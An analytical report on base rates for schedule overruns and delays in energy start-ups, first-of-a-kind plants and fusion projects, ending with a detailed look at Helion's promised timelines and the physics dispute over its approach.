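An exit doesn't show that a company could manufacture its product either. KiOR, which made biofuel from plant waste, listed its shares in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Its early investors could have made a profit even though it never became a lasting producer.

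According to more recent IEA data, more than half of energy start-ups that raise a first round of funding do not raise a second within ten years. Between 2010 and 2025, 40% of American energy start-ups raised a second round within two years of the first, compared with 30% of European ones. The share that never raised a second round was 44% in America and 56% in Europe, though these figures may include companies that had only just raised their first and could still raise another.

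Energy companies are also slow to reach their first funding round. Half of those that first raised money in 2025 were more than three years old, up from 40% in 2015–2019. Half of AI start-ups that raise money do so within about a year of being founded. Early deals in energy are often below $10 million, which is too little to bring a new technology to market.

### Companies with ARPA-E grants

Public grants can give a company more time, because the agency doesn't need to sell a stake. The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy research that is too risky for most private investors. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won the agency's first awards in 2010 with other start-ups in a set of 1,287 American clean-energy companies founded between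 2005 and 2010.

The 25 awardees later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, but they were not clearly more successful in business. After 2010, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of start-ups that had neither applied to ARPA-E nor received grants from the department's renewable energy office. Once Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for differences from before the award, such as funding and patents, that gap could have been due to chance. They also found no clear difference in the share of companies that had exited, or the share that had either exited or were still operating by 2019. With only 25 awardees, the study could have missed a sizeable benefit.

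Start-ups that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged but then turned down did worse than those it funded. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the grants helped or because the agency's staff were good at picking companies.

In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020), several former ARPA-E staff questioned the measures. David Danielson, the agency's first programme director, said that a start-up's purchase by a larger company is more often a sign of failure than of success, because the buyer may pay far less than investors had spent. He also counted more failures than Goldstein and colleagues had. If he is right about both, the share of real successes is lower than the share of exits suggests.

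Danielson and the agency also objected that the study missed companies that grew out of university projects, such as QuantumScape, a battery company from Stanford that was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that already existed when they won the award, so that the groups were comparable. That is the right choice for measuring what a grant does for a start-up, but it leaves out some of what the agency achieved. Danielson had a financial interest, since his investment firm had invested in ten ARPA-E start-ups, including QuantumScape.

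The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* gives the agency's own figures for a wider group that includes university projects. After the agency had spent $2 billion on more than 800 projects, 145 of them (at most 18%) had attracted private investment, and researchers had formed 76 new companies. Many of the projects were still young, so these numbers could rise.

None of these counts shows what share of companies reached volume production, even though more than half of the start-ups in Goldstein and colleagues' data were manufacturers. Patents, investment and exits are easier to find in public records than a factory's output. A base rate for start-ups reaching mass production would have to come from another source and would almost certainly be lower than the exit rate.

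### Missing demand or inferior technology?

A growing number of technologies are on sale but hardly used, which the IEA attributes mainly to a lack of demand. A new product usually costs more than the one it would replace, and its cost falls only as people buy it, so the cost doesn't start to fall until buyers commit to long-term contracts.

Around half of the stalled technologies involve hydrogen, carbon capture, or efficiency and electrification in buildings. A factory that captures its carbon dioxide has to pay for the equipment but gains little unless the government taxes emissions or pays for storage. A landlord may have to pay for insulation that lowers the tenant's bills. The 4.4% yearly rate therefore depends heavily on products that sell badly without government support, and it may be too low for a product that saves its buyer money from the start.

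van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, also emphasise demand. They used records of 149,358 American start-ups in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology and biotechnology, founded between 2000 and 2020. They first tested whether clean-energy companies fail because they need too much money. Energy companies without a digital product raised an average of $94 million between their A-round and their exit, not much more than the $80 million for biotechnology, where venture capital has done well. Digital energy companies needed only about $50 million, but those funded after 2014 did no better than the rest of the energy sector.

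Van den Heuvel and Popp found that companies that raised an A-round were more likely to exit than those that didn't, by 39 points in information technology and 28 in biotechnology, but only 11 in non-digital energy. For energy companies founded from 2010 on, the gap nearly disappeared. This is good evidence against a simple shortage of money in clean energy. If money were unusually scarce, investors could fund only the best companies, and those should do far better than the ones they turned away. The result doesn't show that demand was the problem, because poor products would have the same effect.

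Their more direct test compares start-ups funded before and after January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which made a national price on carbon very unlikely. Clean energy companies made up 4.9% of the start-ups that raised a first A-round in the nine months before the election and 3.7% in the nine months after. The companies funded just before the election also did worse on some measures, which fits the idea that investors had been less selective when they expected the government to create demand.

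The election test covers only about 35 clean-energy companies, and its results depend on the window used. Companies funded in the six months before the election were much less likely to raise further money than those funded in the six months after, but with nine months on each side the difference could be due to chance. With either window, the companies funded before the election were not clearly less likely to reach an exit. The drop in funding is better evidence of what investors expected than of whether customers would have bought the products.

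Nanosolar, Solyndra and MiaSolé failed to establish their thin-film solar panels even though demand for solar power was strong. Germany subsidised it generously throughout the 2000s, and sales grew. But the three companies could not match the scale of conventional silicon production, and the price of silicon panels was plunging, so customers could buy cheaper panels elsewhere.

Electric cars followed a similar course. Yearly sales rose from around 0.5 million in the mid-2010s to more than 6 million in 2021. But according to the IEA, five new manufacturers have gone out of business since 2022, after raising more than $6.5 billion between them.

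Carbon capture has had problems besides demand. Physics Today reports that only the smallest of five government-backed demonstrations at fossil-fuel plants succeeded, and that the technology has suffered from technical difficulties, delays, cost overruns and inconsistent government support. By contrast, five large solar plants built with federal loan guarantees were all still running in 2020.

The IEA accepts that better alternatives will overtake some technologies, and that not all of them should succeed. The latest version of its scenario for reaching net-zero emissions has a third less hydrogen in 2050 than the previous one and a fifth less capture of emissions from industrial processes, but more battery storage. The IEA attributes the cuts partly to slow progress in hydrogen and emissions capture. Some of the technologies now waiting for buyers may therefore be losing to batteries and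 direct electrification, in which case a subsidy would keep them going without making them competitive.

Missing demand seems the better explanation when buyers would be paying for a benefit that goes mostly to others, as with carbon capture. Inferior cost or performance is the more likely explanation when people already buy a rival product that does the same job. Fusion would face this second problem because its electricity would be the same as any other plant's, so a fusion company could charge little extra and would have to compete mainly on cost.

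## Delays in first plants and first factories

Some researchers have studied chemical plants, construction projects and spacecraft whose managers recorded a target before work began. Comparing the target with the result gives an overrun, which shows how wrong the managers were when they committed the money. Overruns cover less than the durations in the earlier studies because they leave out the years before that commitment.

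### From a working prototype to steady output

People building a prototype can pick the best parts, adjust them by hand and stop whenever something looks wrong. A factory has to make thousands of copies at a set speed and cost, so engineers usually begin by redesigning the product for manufacture. They remove parts, relax tolerances where they can and replace slow processes.

According to *Clean energy technology pathways from research to commercialization*, researchers reported a thin-film solar cell with a record efficiency of 15.8% in 1993, but one of the main ways of coating such cells was slow and costly. First Solar, an American manufacturer, helped develop a faster method, then tested its panels for reliability until 2003. In 2004, eleven years after the record, it won its first contract in Germany, which was then a major solar market.

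The company also needs tooling, such as moulds, coating machines and test rigs. Toolmakers build much of this to order and need final drawings before they can finish it. If a late test forces a change in the product, the toolmaker may have to start again.

Buyers also have to approve their suppliers. Almost any good workshop can make ten parts for a prototype, but volume production needs a supplier that can make ten thousand alike. The buyer tests samples, inspects the factory and approves the process, and often does this again if the supplier changes a material or moves to another site.

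The next step is a pilot line, a small version of the factory that runs the real process. The *New Technology White Paper* from IPA, a consultancy that studies industrial projects, lists recurring mistakes at this stage. Companies don't realize they need a pilot until work on the first commercial plant is well advanced, or they run the pilot on clean laboratory materials even though the plant will have to use less pure ones. They also base the schedule on calendar dates rather than on how mature the technology is.

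As production ramps up, several shortfalls that don't look disastrous alone multiply. If the machines run at 60% of their planned speed for 70% of the planned hours, and 80% of the units pass inspection, output is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34% of the plan.

*Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981) measured how long continuous steel casting, then a new process, took to get from the first good unit to regular production at full capacity. Six years was not unusual for factories using new processes.

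### Yield and late parts

Yield is the share of units that come out good, and it falls quickly when production takes many steps. If each of ten steps spoils 5% of the units, the final yield is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a factory has to start about 1,670 units to ship 1,000 good ones. If each step spoils only 1%, the yield is about 90%, and the factory has to start about 1,106.

When each of ten steps has a 95% yield, raising one step to 99% lifts the final yield only from 60% to 62%, so engineers have to improve nearly all ten. Confirming each repair also takes time, because engineers need hundreds of units to tell a 1% defect rate from a 2% one.

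The same arithmetic applies to deliveries. If a product needs 20 parts and each has a 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is only 36% (0.95²⁰). Raising that to 90% would require each part to have about a 99.5% chance of arriving on time.

Suppose a product needs 20 parts, and each part independently has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving three months late and otherwise arrives on time. The average delay per part is only four or five days. But the product can't be finished until every part arrives, so it is three months late in 64% of cases, and its average delay is almost two months. A shortage of memory or packaging can hold up an otherwise finished AI chip in the same way.

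Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. If a shared cause such as a port strike often makes many parts late at once, the chance of getting a full set on time is higher than 36%. A company can also order early or keep spare stock, but this is hard with a new product because engineers may change the parts after the company has bought them.

### Chemical plants with new process steps

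*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study from the American research institute RAND, draws on unusually detailed factory records. It uses about 400 items of data on each of 44 commercial plants in the United States and Canada. The plants made or processed chemicals, fuels and minerals, and cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. Most used some new technology, though the sample included a few standard plants for comparison.

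Research and development took an average of 25 months, project definition 14, engineering 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. These add up to seven and a half years, but the stages often overlapped. Companies had planned for about three and a half months of start-up, half the actual average. Most plants finished start-up within four months, but a few very slow ones, including one that took 34 months, raised the average.

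Merrow and colleagues report that design errors rarely delayed construction. Late materials and worker shortages were more common causes of delay. The design errors came to light during start-up, after the owner had paid for the plant. Construction that is on schedule is therefore weak evidence that the plant will work on schedule.

The earliest cost estimates averaged 49% of the plants' final cost, even after the researchers adjusted for inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes in the plant's planned size or products. Estimates made when engineering was nearly complete averaged 93%. Early estimates were least accurate for plants with many linked steps, a poorly defined site and a lot of unproven technology. For each additional 10% of the investment in unproven steps, the estimate was about three percentage points lower as a share of the final cost.

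The plants' output also fell short of design capacity, averaging about 40% in the first three months and 72% in the second half of the first year. Owners usually expected at least 85% by then, and 22 of the 43 plants with output records missed that level. The nine plants without any new steps averaged 94% in that half-year, compared with 66% for the rest.

The researchers fitted a formula to output in months 7 to 12, as a percentage of design capacity:

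$$\text{Output} = 85.8 - 9.7N + 0.33B - 4.1W - 17.9S$$

N is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially. B is the percentage of heat and material flows that engineers knew from earlier plants rather than calculated from theory. W is the difficulty of handling waste during development, on a scale from 0 to 5. S is 1 for a plant that mainly processes solids and 0 for any other plant.

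For a liquids plant with one new step, 80% of its flows known from earlier plants and a waste score of 1, the formula gives 98% of capacity. For one with four new steps, 30% of its flows known and a waste score of 3, it gives 45%, or about 27% if the plant handles solids.

The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than the fraction of steps that were new, and much better than the new steps' share of the cost. This makes sense because one failed step can stop the whole plant, however little that step cost and however many proven steps surround it.

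The formula accounts for 90% of the variation among these plants, but it would probably predict others less well, because the researchers chose its four variables from a long list and tested them on the same 43 plants. Companies also chose which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to pick any for being unusually good or bad.

Even so, the pattern is bad news for fusion, because a first fusion power plant would have several new steps and few measurements from earlier plants. That would put it at the poor end of this sample or outside its range. Merrow and colleagues also found no relationship between building a pilot plant, a common remedy, and better estimates or output, though gaps in their data made this hard to test.

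### Schedule overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, has collected data on many more projects, in less detail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared planned and actual construction times in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. They counted from the decision to build until a project began to earn revenue.

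| Type of project | Projects | Average schedule overrun | Share finished late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 124 | 36% | 76% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 44% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |

A few very late projects raise these averages. In the National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, overran their schedules by 61% on average, but the median overrun was 40%. At those rates, a reactor planned to take six years would take about eight and a half years in a typical case and nearly ten on average.

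Boston University (2025) similarly reports that energy projects took on average almost two years longer than planned and cost 40% more, and that nuclear projects did worst on both measures. The study covered 662 projects in 83 countries, and hydrogen and carbon capture projects also performed poorly, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*.

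Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, attribute the difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit that was modular from the start, while engineers tailor most nuclear plants and dams to their sites. In their latest data, which cover costs rather than schedules, 2% of solar projects and 55% of nuclear projects went over budget by more than half.

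Repetition very likely helps, but this comparison favours solar power. A solar farm is timed from the decision to install panels that a factory already makes in volume. That leaves out the decades of cell development and the 11 years First Solar took to go from a record cell to a German contract, whereas each nuclear project includes much of the work of making a reactor. The 0% is therefore a poor guide for a company that still has to learn how to make its product, though it is a good guide to how punctually builders install a mature one.

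### Immature technology at the start

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) tests whether new technology is associated with delay. It compares the technology readiness level of 28 NASA programmes at the start with how far each one overran its original schedule.

| Readiness level at the start | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|
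| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

At that rate, a five-year plan that began at level 4 would take almost nine years, and one that began at level 8 would take about five years and four months. Dubos and colleagues fitted a smooth curve in which each extra level cuts the expected overrun by about 43%. But most of the improvement in the raw figures comes between levels 5 and 6, when engineers first show a prototype working in realistic conditions. With only about six programmes at each level, that improvement could be due to chance.

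Overruns also varied widely within each level. At every level, even level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time, and the worst overruns were roughly two and a half times the average. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual programmes at low levels had built generous margins into their schedules, but they had no data to check this.

American weapons programmes show a similar pattern. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2007 that costs had grown by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those with mature ones. Only 16% of the programmes had fully mature technologies when development began.

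The Pentagon has since created a faster route, meant to produce a prototype or usable equipment within two to five years. GAO found that almost half the programmes on this route entered it with immature technologies. In Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO's Shelby Oakley says this is why equipment is not reaching the forces any faster. But programmes that start with immature technology also tend to be more ambitious, so they might have been late for other reasons too.

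### Four dated cases

Individual histories can show the step at which a project got stuck, which the averages do not. These four projects are well known partly because they went badly, so their delays are longer than a forecaster should expect from a typical project.

| Project | Plan | Result | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 reactor, Finland | Start construction in 2005, operate in 2009 | Regular operation in 2023 | Detailed design unfinished when construction began |
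| NuScale small reactors, Idaho | First power around 2024, later 2029 | Cancelled in 2023 before construction | Redesign, then too few committed customers |
| Northvolt battery factory, Sweden | First output in 2020, 32 gigawatt-hours a year by 2023 | First cell at the end of 2021, bankruptcy in 2025 | Ramp |
| Tesla 4680 battery cell, United States | 100 gigawatt-hours a year in 2022 | About 8–10 gigawatt-hours in total by September 2024 | New method of making electrodes |

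Olkiluoto 3 was the first EPR, a large French–German reactor design, to start construction. Its builders planned for about four years and took almost 18. They began before finishing the detailed design, and some of their subcontractors had little nuclear experience. Inspectors found problems with the concrete base and the welds in the steel lining, and the builders and the regulator then spent years settling the design of the control system. The reactor first supplied the grid in 2022, but cracks in its feedwater pumps delayed regular operation until the following spring. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, has also had long delays with large one-off components.

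Small reactor projects can fall behind before construction starts, as NuScale's did. A group of utilities in the western United States planned to buy 12 reactor modules of 50 megawatts each. NuScale later raised the output to 77 megawatts and the plan shrank to six modules, which improved the projected economics but required a new regulatory review. In January 2023 the target price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few towns signed up, and the partners cancelled the project that November. The plant was never built, so it has no construction overrun and would be missing from a database of completed plants.

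Northvolt had a working pilot line in Västerås before its main factory in Skellefteå made a cell. A lack of money or customers stopped many clean-energy start-ups, but Northvolt had raised billions of dollars and had large orders from carmakers. In 2023 the factory still produced less than 1% of its installed equipment's theoretical capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year. Workers could not get the machines to run steadily with a high enough yield. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

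Tesla announced its 4680 battery cell in September 2020. It planned to coat the electrodes with dry powder, eliminating the solvent and long drying ovens used in an ordinary battery factory. It delivered the first cars with the new cells about 18 months later, in 2022, but only the anodes in those cells were dry-coated. Cathodes were much harder to dry-coat at speed. Tesla made its 100 millionth 4680 cell in September 2024. At roughly 0.08 to 0.1 kilowatt-hours per cell, that brought its total output to 8 to 10 gigawatt-hours, no more than a tenth of what it had planned to make in 2022 alone.

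The company's timetable was therefore fairly reliable about when customers would first drive a car with 4680 cells, but badly wrong about volume.

### Novelty, management and regulation

Critics can argue that overruns mostly reflect bad management or changing rules, and that a well-run company under a sensible regulator would do far better. Projects with established technology give this argument some support, because they also run late and novelty can't explain much of their delay. Roads overran their schedules by 20% on average in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, and IPA (2016) found that gas-processing plants missed theirs by nearly 30%. The overruns of dams have stayed about the same for 60 years.

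Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame the estimates for delays. They argue that planners are too optimistic or deliberately promise too much to win approval. In their view, honest mistakes would make about as many projects early as late. In the Niagara Tunnel Project in Canada, planners added 36 weeks to the tunnelling schedule to be 90% certain of meeting it. They expected to finish in late 2009 but finished in March 2013, 42 months late.

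That last inference is too strong for new technology. Merrow and colleagues point out that the problems engineers discover during development almost always add work, such as installing a unit to remove an impurity or switching to a more expensive alloy to resist corrosion. Honest estimators who do not yet know about those problems will therefore underestimate most of the time. Either explanation would produce a one-sided record, so the record cannot show which is correct.

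The RAND data separate outside events from the technology more clearly. Merrow and colleagues expected new regulations to be a major cause of underestimated costs, but found that they were "almost completely wrong" because companies had foreseen most of the changes. Unforeseen regulations accounted for only about a tenth of the underestimation, and all outside causes together, including inflation and strikes, accounted for about a quarter.

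The effect of management is harder to isolate. The researchers could not estimate what poor management cost, and their measures of it were too weakly related to the results for them to correct for it. Myers and Devey studied the same plants again in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes* (1984), but had too little management data for more than an exploratory analysis.

One result suggests that poor preparation is more expensive when the technology is new. Each step towards a less defined project, on a scale of project definition, lowered the cost estimate relative to the final cost by about 4 percentage points if the process was proven or nearly so, and by more than 6 if it was still in research and development. Managers decide how much preparation to pay for, so part of the cost overrun that seems to come from new technology results from their decisions.

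All 28 programmes in the NASA comparison belonged to one agency and shared much of the same management culture and the same rules, yet those with less mature technology overran by far more. The comparison therefore helps separate the effect of immature technology from the effects of management and regulation. Flyvbjerg's comparison of nuclear and solar power cannot separate them, because it mixes first plants with later ones and the two industries differ in size, regulation and many other ways.

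The EPR at Taishan, China, is a partial comparison for Olkiluoto. Its builders took about nine years, from 2009 to 2018, to bring it into commercial operation. The same basic design took twice as long in Finland, so the reactor's novelty cannot explain all of Olkiluoto's delay. But Taishan also took about twice as long as planned, even though its builders had an experienced workforce, a government that wanted the plant, and the chance to learn from mistakes already made in Finland.

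Overrun records leave out the time that regulation was expected to take. The US review of NuScale's first design took about three and a half years, close to what the regulator had scheduled, so it lengthened the project without adding to its overrun.

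## Fusion predictions compared with results

Nobody has finished a fusion power plant, so planned schedules can't be compared with actual ones, as they can for fission reactors and battery factories. But physicists and companies have published dates for fusion power for decades, and many of those dates have passed.

### Researchers' forecasts

For *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that gave a time until fusion power. They searched academic databases for fusion terms combined with phrases such as "years away", and used the midpoint of any range. They separated forecasts of a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, from forecasts of the first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each group. The waits in this table come from the demonstration plant curve, and each expected date is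 the year of the forecast plus the wait.

| Year of forecast | Expected wait | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

In both 2012 and 2022, researchers expected a demonstration fusion plant in about 2040, so the expected wait fell only by the ten years that had passed. This was better than the previous two decades, when the expected date slipped by 29 years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress towards fusion is accelerating, but the expected dates don't show that.

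If a forecast is right, the remaining wait shrinks by one year every year. In straight-line fits to all the forecasts, the predicted wait shrank by only 0.25 years per year for demonstration and 0.43 for commercial fusion. The expected dates therefore moved later by an average of seven to nine months each year. Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the predicted wait may not be shrinking at all, as in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away.

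About a dozen entries in the sample are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away. One is a 2011 book that mentions the idea that fusion is always 50 years away in order to dispel it. Takeda and colleagues count the book as a forecast of 50 years because they assume that authors quote figures they agree with. Another entry, from 2021, quotes a plant due to start in 2025 and reactors on sale in the early 2030s, but Takeda and colleagues list it in their table as 19 years away. The predicted wait for 1992 depends almost entirely on one publication from 1989. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their review was not systematic and that many of the statements are opinions.

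Even with perfect data, a shorter predicted wait would show only that researchers had become more confident, perhaps because investors had arrived. We can judge the forecasts' accuracy only against results, and few of the predicted dates have passed. A 1989 publication put fusion energy 10 or 20 years away, one from 2005 gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and one from 2016 said that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years off. All three were too early. An article from 2000 said "at least 25 years", which was correct but would have been correct however long the delay.

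### Promises with dates

Companies and public laboratories have made more specific promises, which are easier to check.

| Developer | Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | Ignition | 2009 | 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| ITER | First plasma | 2006 | 2016 | Start of research now planned for 2034 |
| Lockheed Martin | Prototype of a compact reactor | 2014 | 2019 | No prototype; project abandoned |
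| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Powerful superconducting magnet | 2018 | 2021 | Achieved in September 2021 |
| TAE Technologies | Start of commercialisation | 2019 | 2024 | First plant now planned for the early 2030s |
| General Fusion | Demonstration plant in England | 2021 | 2025 | Not built; smaller machine built in Canada |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Scientific breakeven in its SPARC machine | 2021 | 2025 | Start moved to 2027 |
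| Helion | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype | 2021 | 2024 | Not reported; goal changed |
| Helion | Orion power plant online | 2023 | 2028 | Under construction |

The National Ignition Facility is the only case here in which a whole machine eventually reached the performance its developers had promised. Engineers finished it in 2009, and the laboratory planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. The lasers worked, but the fuel capsules did not compress as evenly as computer models had predicted. Ignition took more than 13 years instead of the planned period of about three and a half. By May 2026 the facility had achieved ignition ten times, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*.

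None of that delay was construction time, so a fusion company that has finished building its machine may still be years from the result the machine was meant to produce.

ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected first plasma ten years later. They later moved the date to 2025. In 2024 the organisation dropped that milestone and planned to start research in 2034 with a more complete machine, so the 2025 and 2034 dates mark different milestones. It also postponed the use of deuterium–tritium fuel, which ITER needs for its main results, from 2035 to 2039. Some large components did not fit together, and cooling pipes corroded and needed repair. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, says the capital cost has risen from about $5 billion to $25 billion, though he wants the United States to move money from magnetic fusion to laser fusion.

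Private companies often present themselves as faster than ITER, and their delays so far are shorter. But most of their promises are much more recent, so delays have had less time to build up. Lack of money explains some of the missed dates, but not all. General Fusion ran short of money in 2025 and cut about a quarter of its staff, but Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised about $3.9 billion and is still about two years late with SPARC.

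The company did deliver its magnet on time, though that was one component, which engineers could test without a plasma. Two promises from one company are weak evidence, but it is reasonable to expect dates for hardware to be more reliable than dates for the performance of a new plasma.

The table contains well-known promises, and journalists remember the broken ones best. The US Department of Energy has a more systematic record. In *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian describe a programme they worked on. The department agrees milestones with fusion companies and pays only after checking that the companies have met them. It selected eight companies in May 2023. By September 2026 it had committed $115.1 million to them and paid out $36.5 million, or 32%.

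Some of the other 68% of milestones are not yet due, and contract negotiations took many months, so the companies haven't necessarily failed at them. Many companies also removed technical goals from their agreements to avoid conditions on inventions and reporting. Companies can keep the details of their milestones secret for up to 30 years, so outsiders can't use the programme to work out how often they meet their targets.

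### Helion and Polaris

Helion has published unusually early dates and is building a plant for a paying customer. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a critic's Reddit list of Helion's older predictions. In 2014 David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that he hoped to reach net energy gain within three years, "if our physics holds". News sites reported predictions of two years in 2015, "a couple of years" in 2016 and less than three years in 2018. One also reported a prediction of a 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019.

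The list is second-hand and leaves out most of the context, but NEI Magazine's *Helion advances fusion energy program* also reports a three-year estimate from 2014. The 2021 prediction comes directly from the company. In *Announcing Helion's latest fundraise of $500 million*, Kirtley (2021) wrote that he expected Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Over those seven years, Helion kept predicting that it would reach its goal in two or three years, though the goal was sometimes energy gain and sometimes electricity.

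Polaris works in pulses. Capacitors, which store electricity and release it very quickly, send current through magnetic coils to form a ring of plasma at each end of a 19-metre machine. The coils drive the rings together at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour, and the plasma heats up as the rings merge. Other coils compress it until some of the nuclei fuse. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which generates a current in the coils that recharges the capacitors. Helion hopes to recover most of the energy it puts in.

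Helion expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity in 2024, but the machine didn't start running until December of that year. Helion (2026) announced in February 2026 that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees Celsius, both firsts for a private company. As of that spring, no published results had confirmed net electricity, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

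Helion has also changed its goal for Polaris. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says the word "net" did not suit the prototype's commercial purpose and was less clear than the company had intended. Polaris now only has to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which means converting some of the fusion energy into electricity in the capacitors.

This is a much easier goal, because Polaris could meet it while losing energy overall. If the capacitors released 50 megajoules in a pulse and got back 45, of which fusion supplied 1, Polaris would have produced electricity from fusion but lost 5 megajoules. Helion says it will measure the capacitors' voltage before and after each pulse and show that part of the returned energy came from fusion. It still describes producing electricity from fusion as something Polaris will do.

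Helion's funding also suggests that it has not met all its targets. In 2021 investors offered another $1.7 billion if Helion reached certain milestones. Helion (2026) reported that investors had put in a total of $1.5 billion by June 2026, so they can't have paid the milestone money in full. They are still willing to invest, however, and in September Helion added $35 million to its latest round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

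### Orion

In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from Orion, a fusion plant it is now building in Malaga, Washington. It began work on the site in July 2025. By June 2026 it had finished the assembly and office building and started earthwork for the generator building, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). That month Washington State granted Helion two licences, one for radioactive materials and one for radioactive emissions to the air. Helion still needed an agreement to connect Orion to the grid. It says no other company has the approvals to build and operate a fusion power plant.

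American regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like nuclear reactors, so Helion avoided the kind of design review that took NuScale years. Licensing seems unlikely to be the main cause of delay for this plant.

In July 2025, Helion (2025) said it was on track to provide Microsoft with energy by 2028. In 2026 it removed a prediction that its Orion plant would produce electricity by then, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Helion now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations in 2028", but doesn't define "initial operations". Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, said at a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 megawatts that year. Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

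Siebens's statement backs away from the earlier plan less than it seems to. According to World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant*, the plant was to go online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after ramping up for about a year, so full power was probably never due before 2029. The removal of the electricity prediction matters more, though Helion doesn't seem to have given up the target. In September 2026 the company still said it planned to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

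Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying electricity, and both companies declined to comment. A prediction that "Orion will open in 2028" could mean a grid connection, the first surplus electricity or steady sales, which have very different probabilities.

Helion is also still working on the plasma physics while it builds its plant, Orion. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a new machine, less than an eighth the size of Polaris, for studying how the plasma rings form and merge. An engineering director said earlier prototypes had raised further questions about this. Helion planned to start the machine by the end of summer 2026, which would leave about two years to use the results in Orion's final design. Starting construction before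 the design is complete is a common cause of delay in first plants.

### The physics dispute

Two papers from 2026 question whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he also said he was pessimistic that any fusion company's reactor would produce electricity.

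The formula from Wurzel and Hsu shows why that would be serious. With the efficiencies in the earlier example, 95% for recovery and 90% for heating, the machine produces net electricity once its gain exceeds 0.17. If recovery falls to 85%, the threshold rises to 0.31, and at 70% it is 0.59. Lower efficiency would therefore make Helion's task harder but not hopeless. But if the gain is only 0.01, the machine loses about 14% of its electricity on every pulse, even with 95% recovery.

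Neutrons carry away about 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion, and a magnetic field can't recover it. Helion eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which release most of their energy as charged particles. That fuel must be heated to about 200 million degrees, hotter than Polaris has reached.

Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues questioned a different assumption, that Helion can keep the ions in its plasma much hotter than the electrons. Helion wants this because only the ions, which are bare nuclei, fuse, while the electrons take up energy and radiate some of it away. Lackner's group argues that collisions would pass so much heat from the ions to the electrons that the conditions for net energy become "much more demanding" than the company's analysis suggests.

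Helion replies that the ions need to stay hotter than the electrons only long enough to fuse and return their energy, in a pulse lasting less than a thousandth of a second. It also says it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

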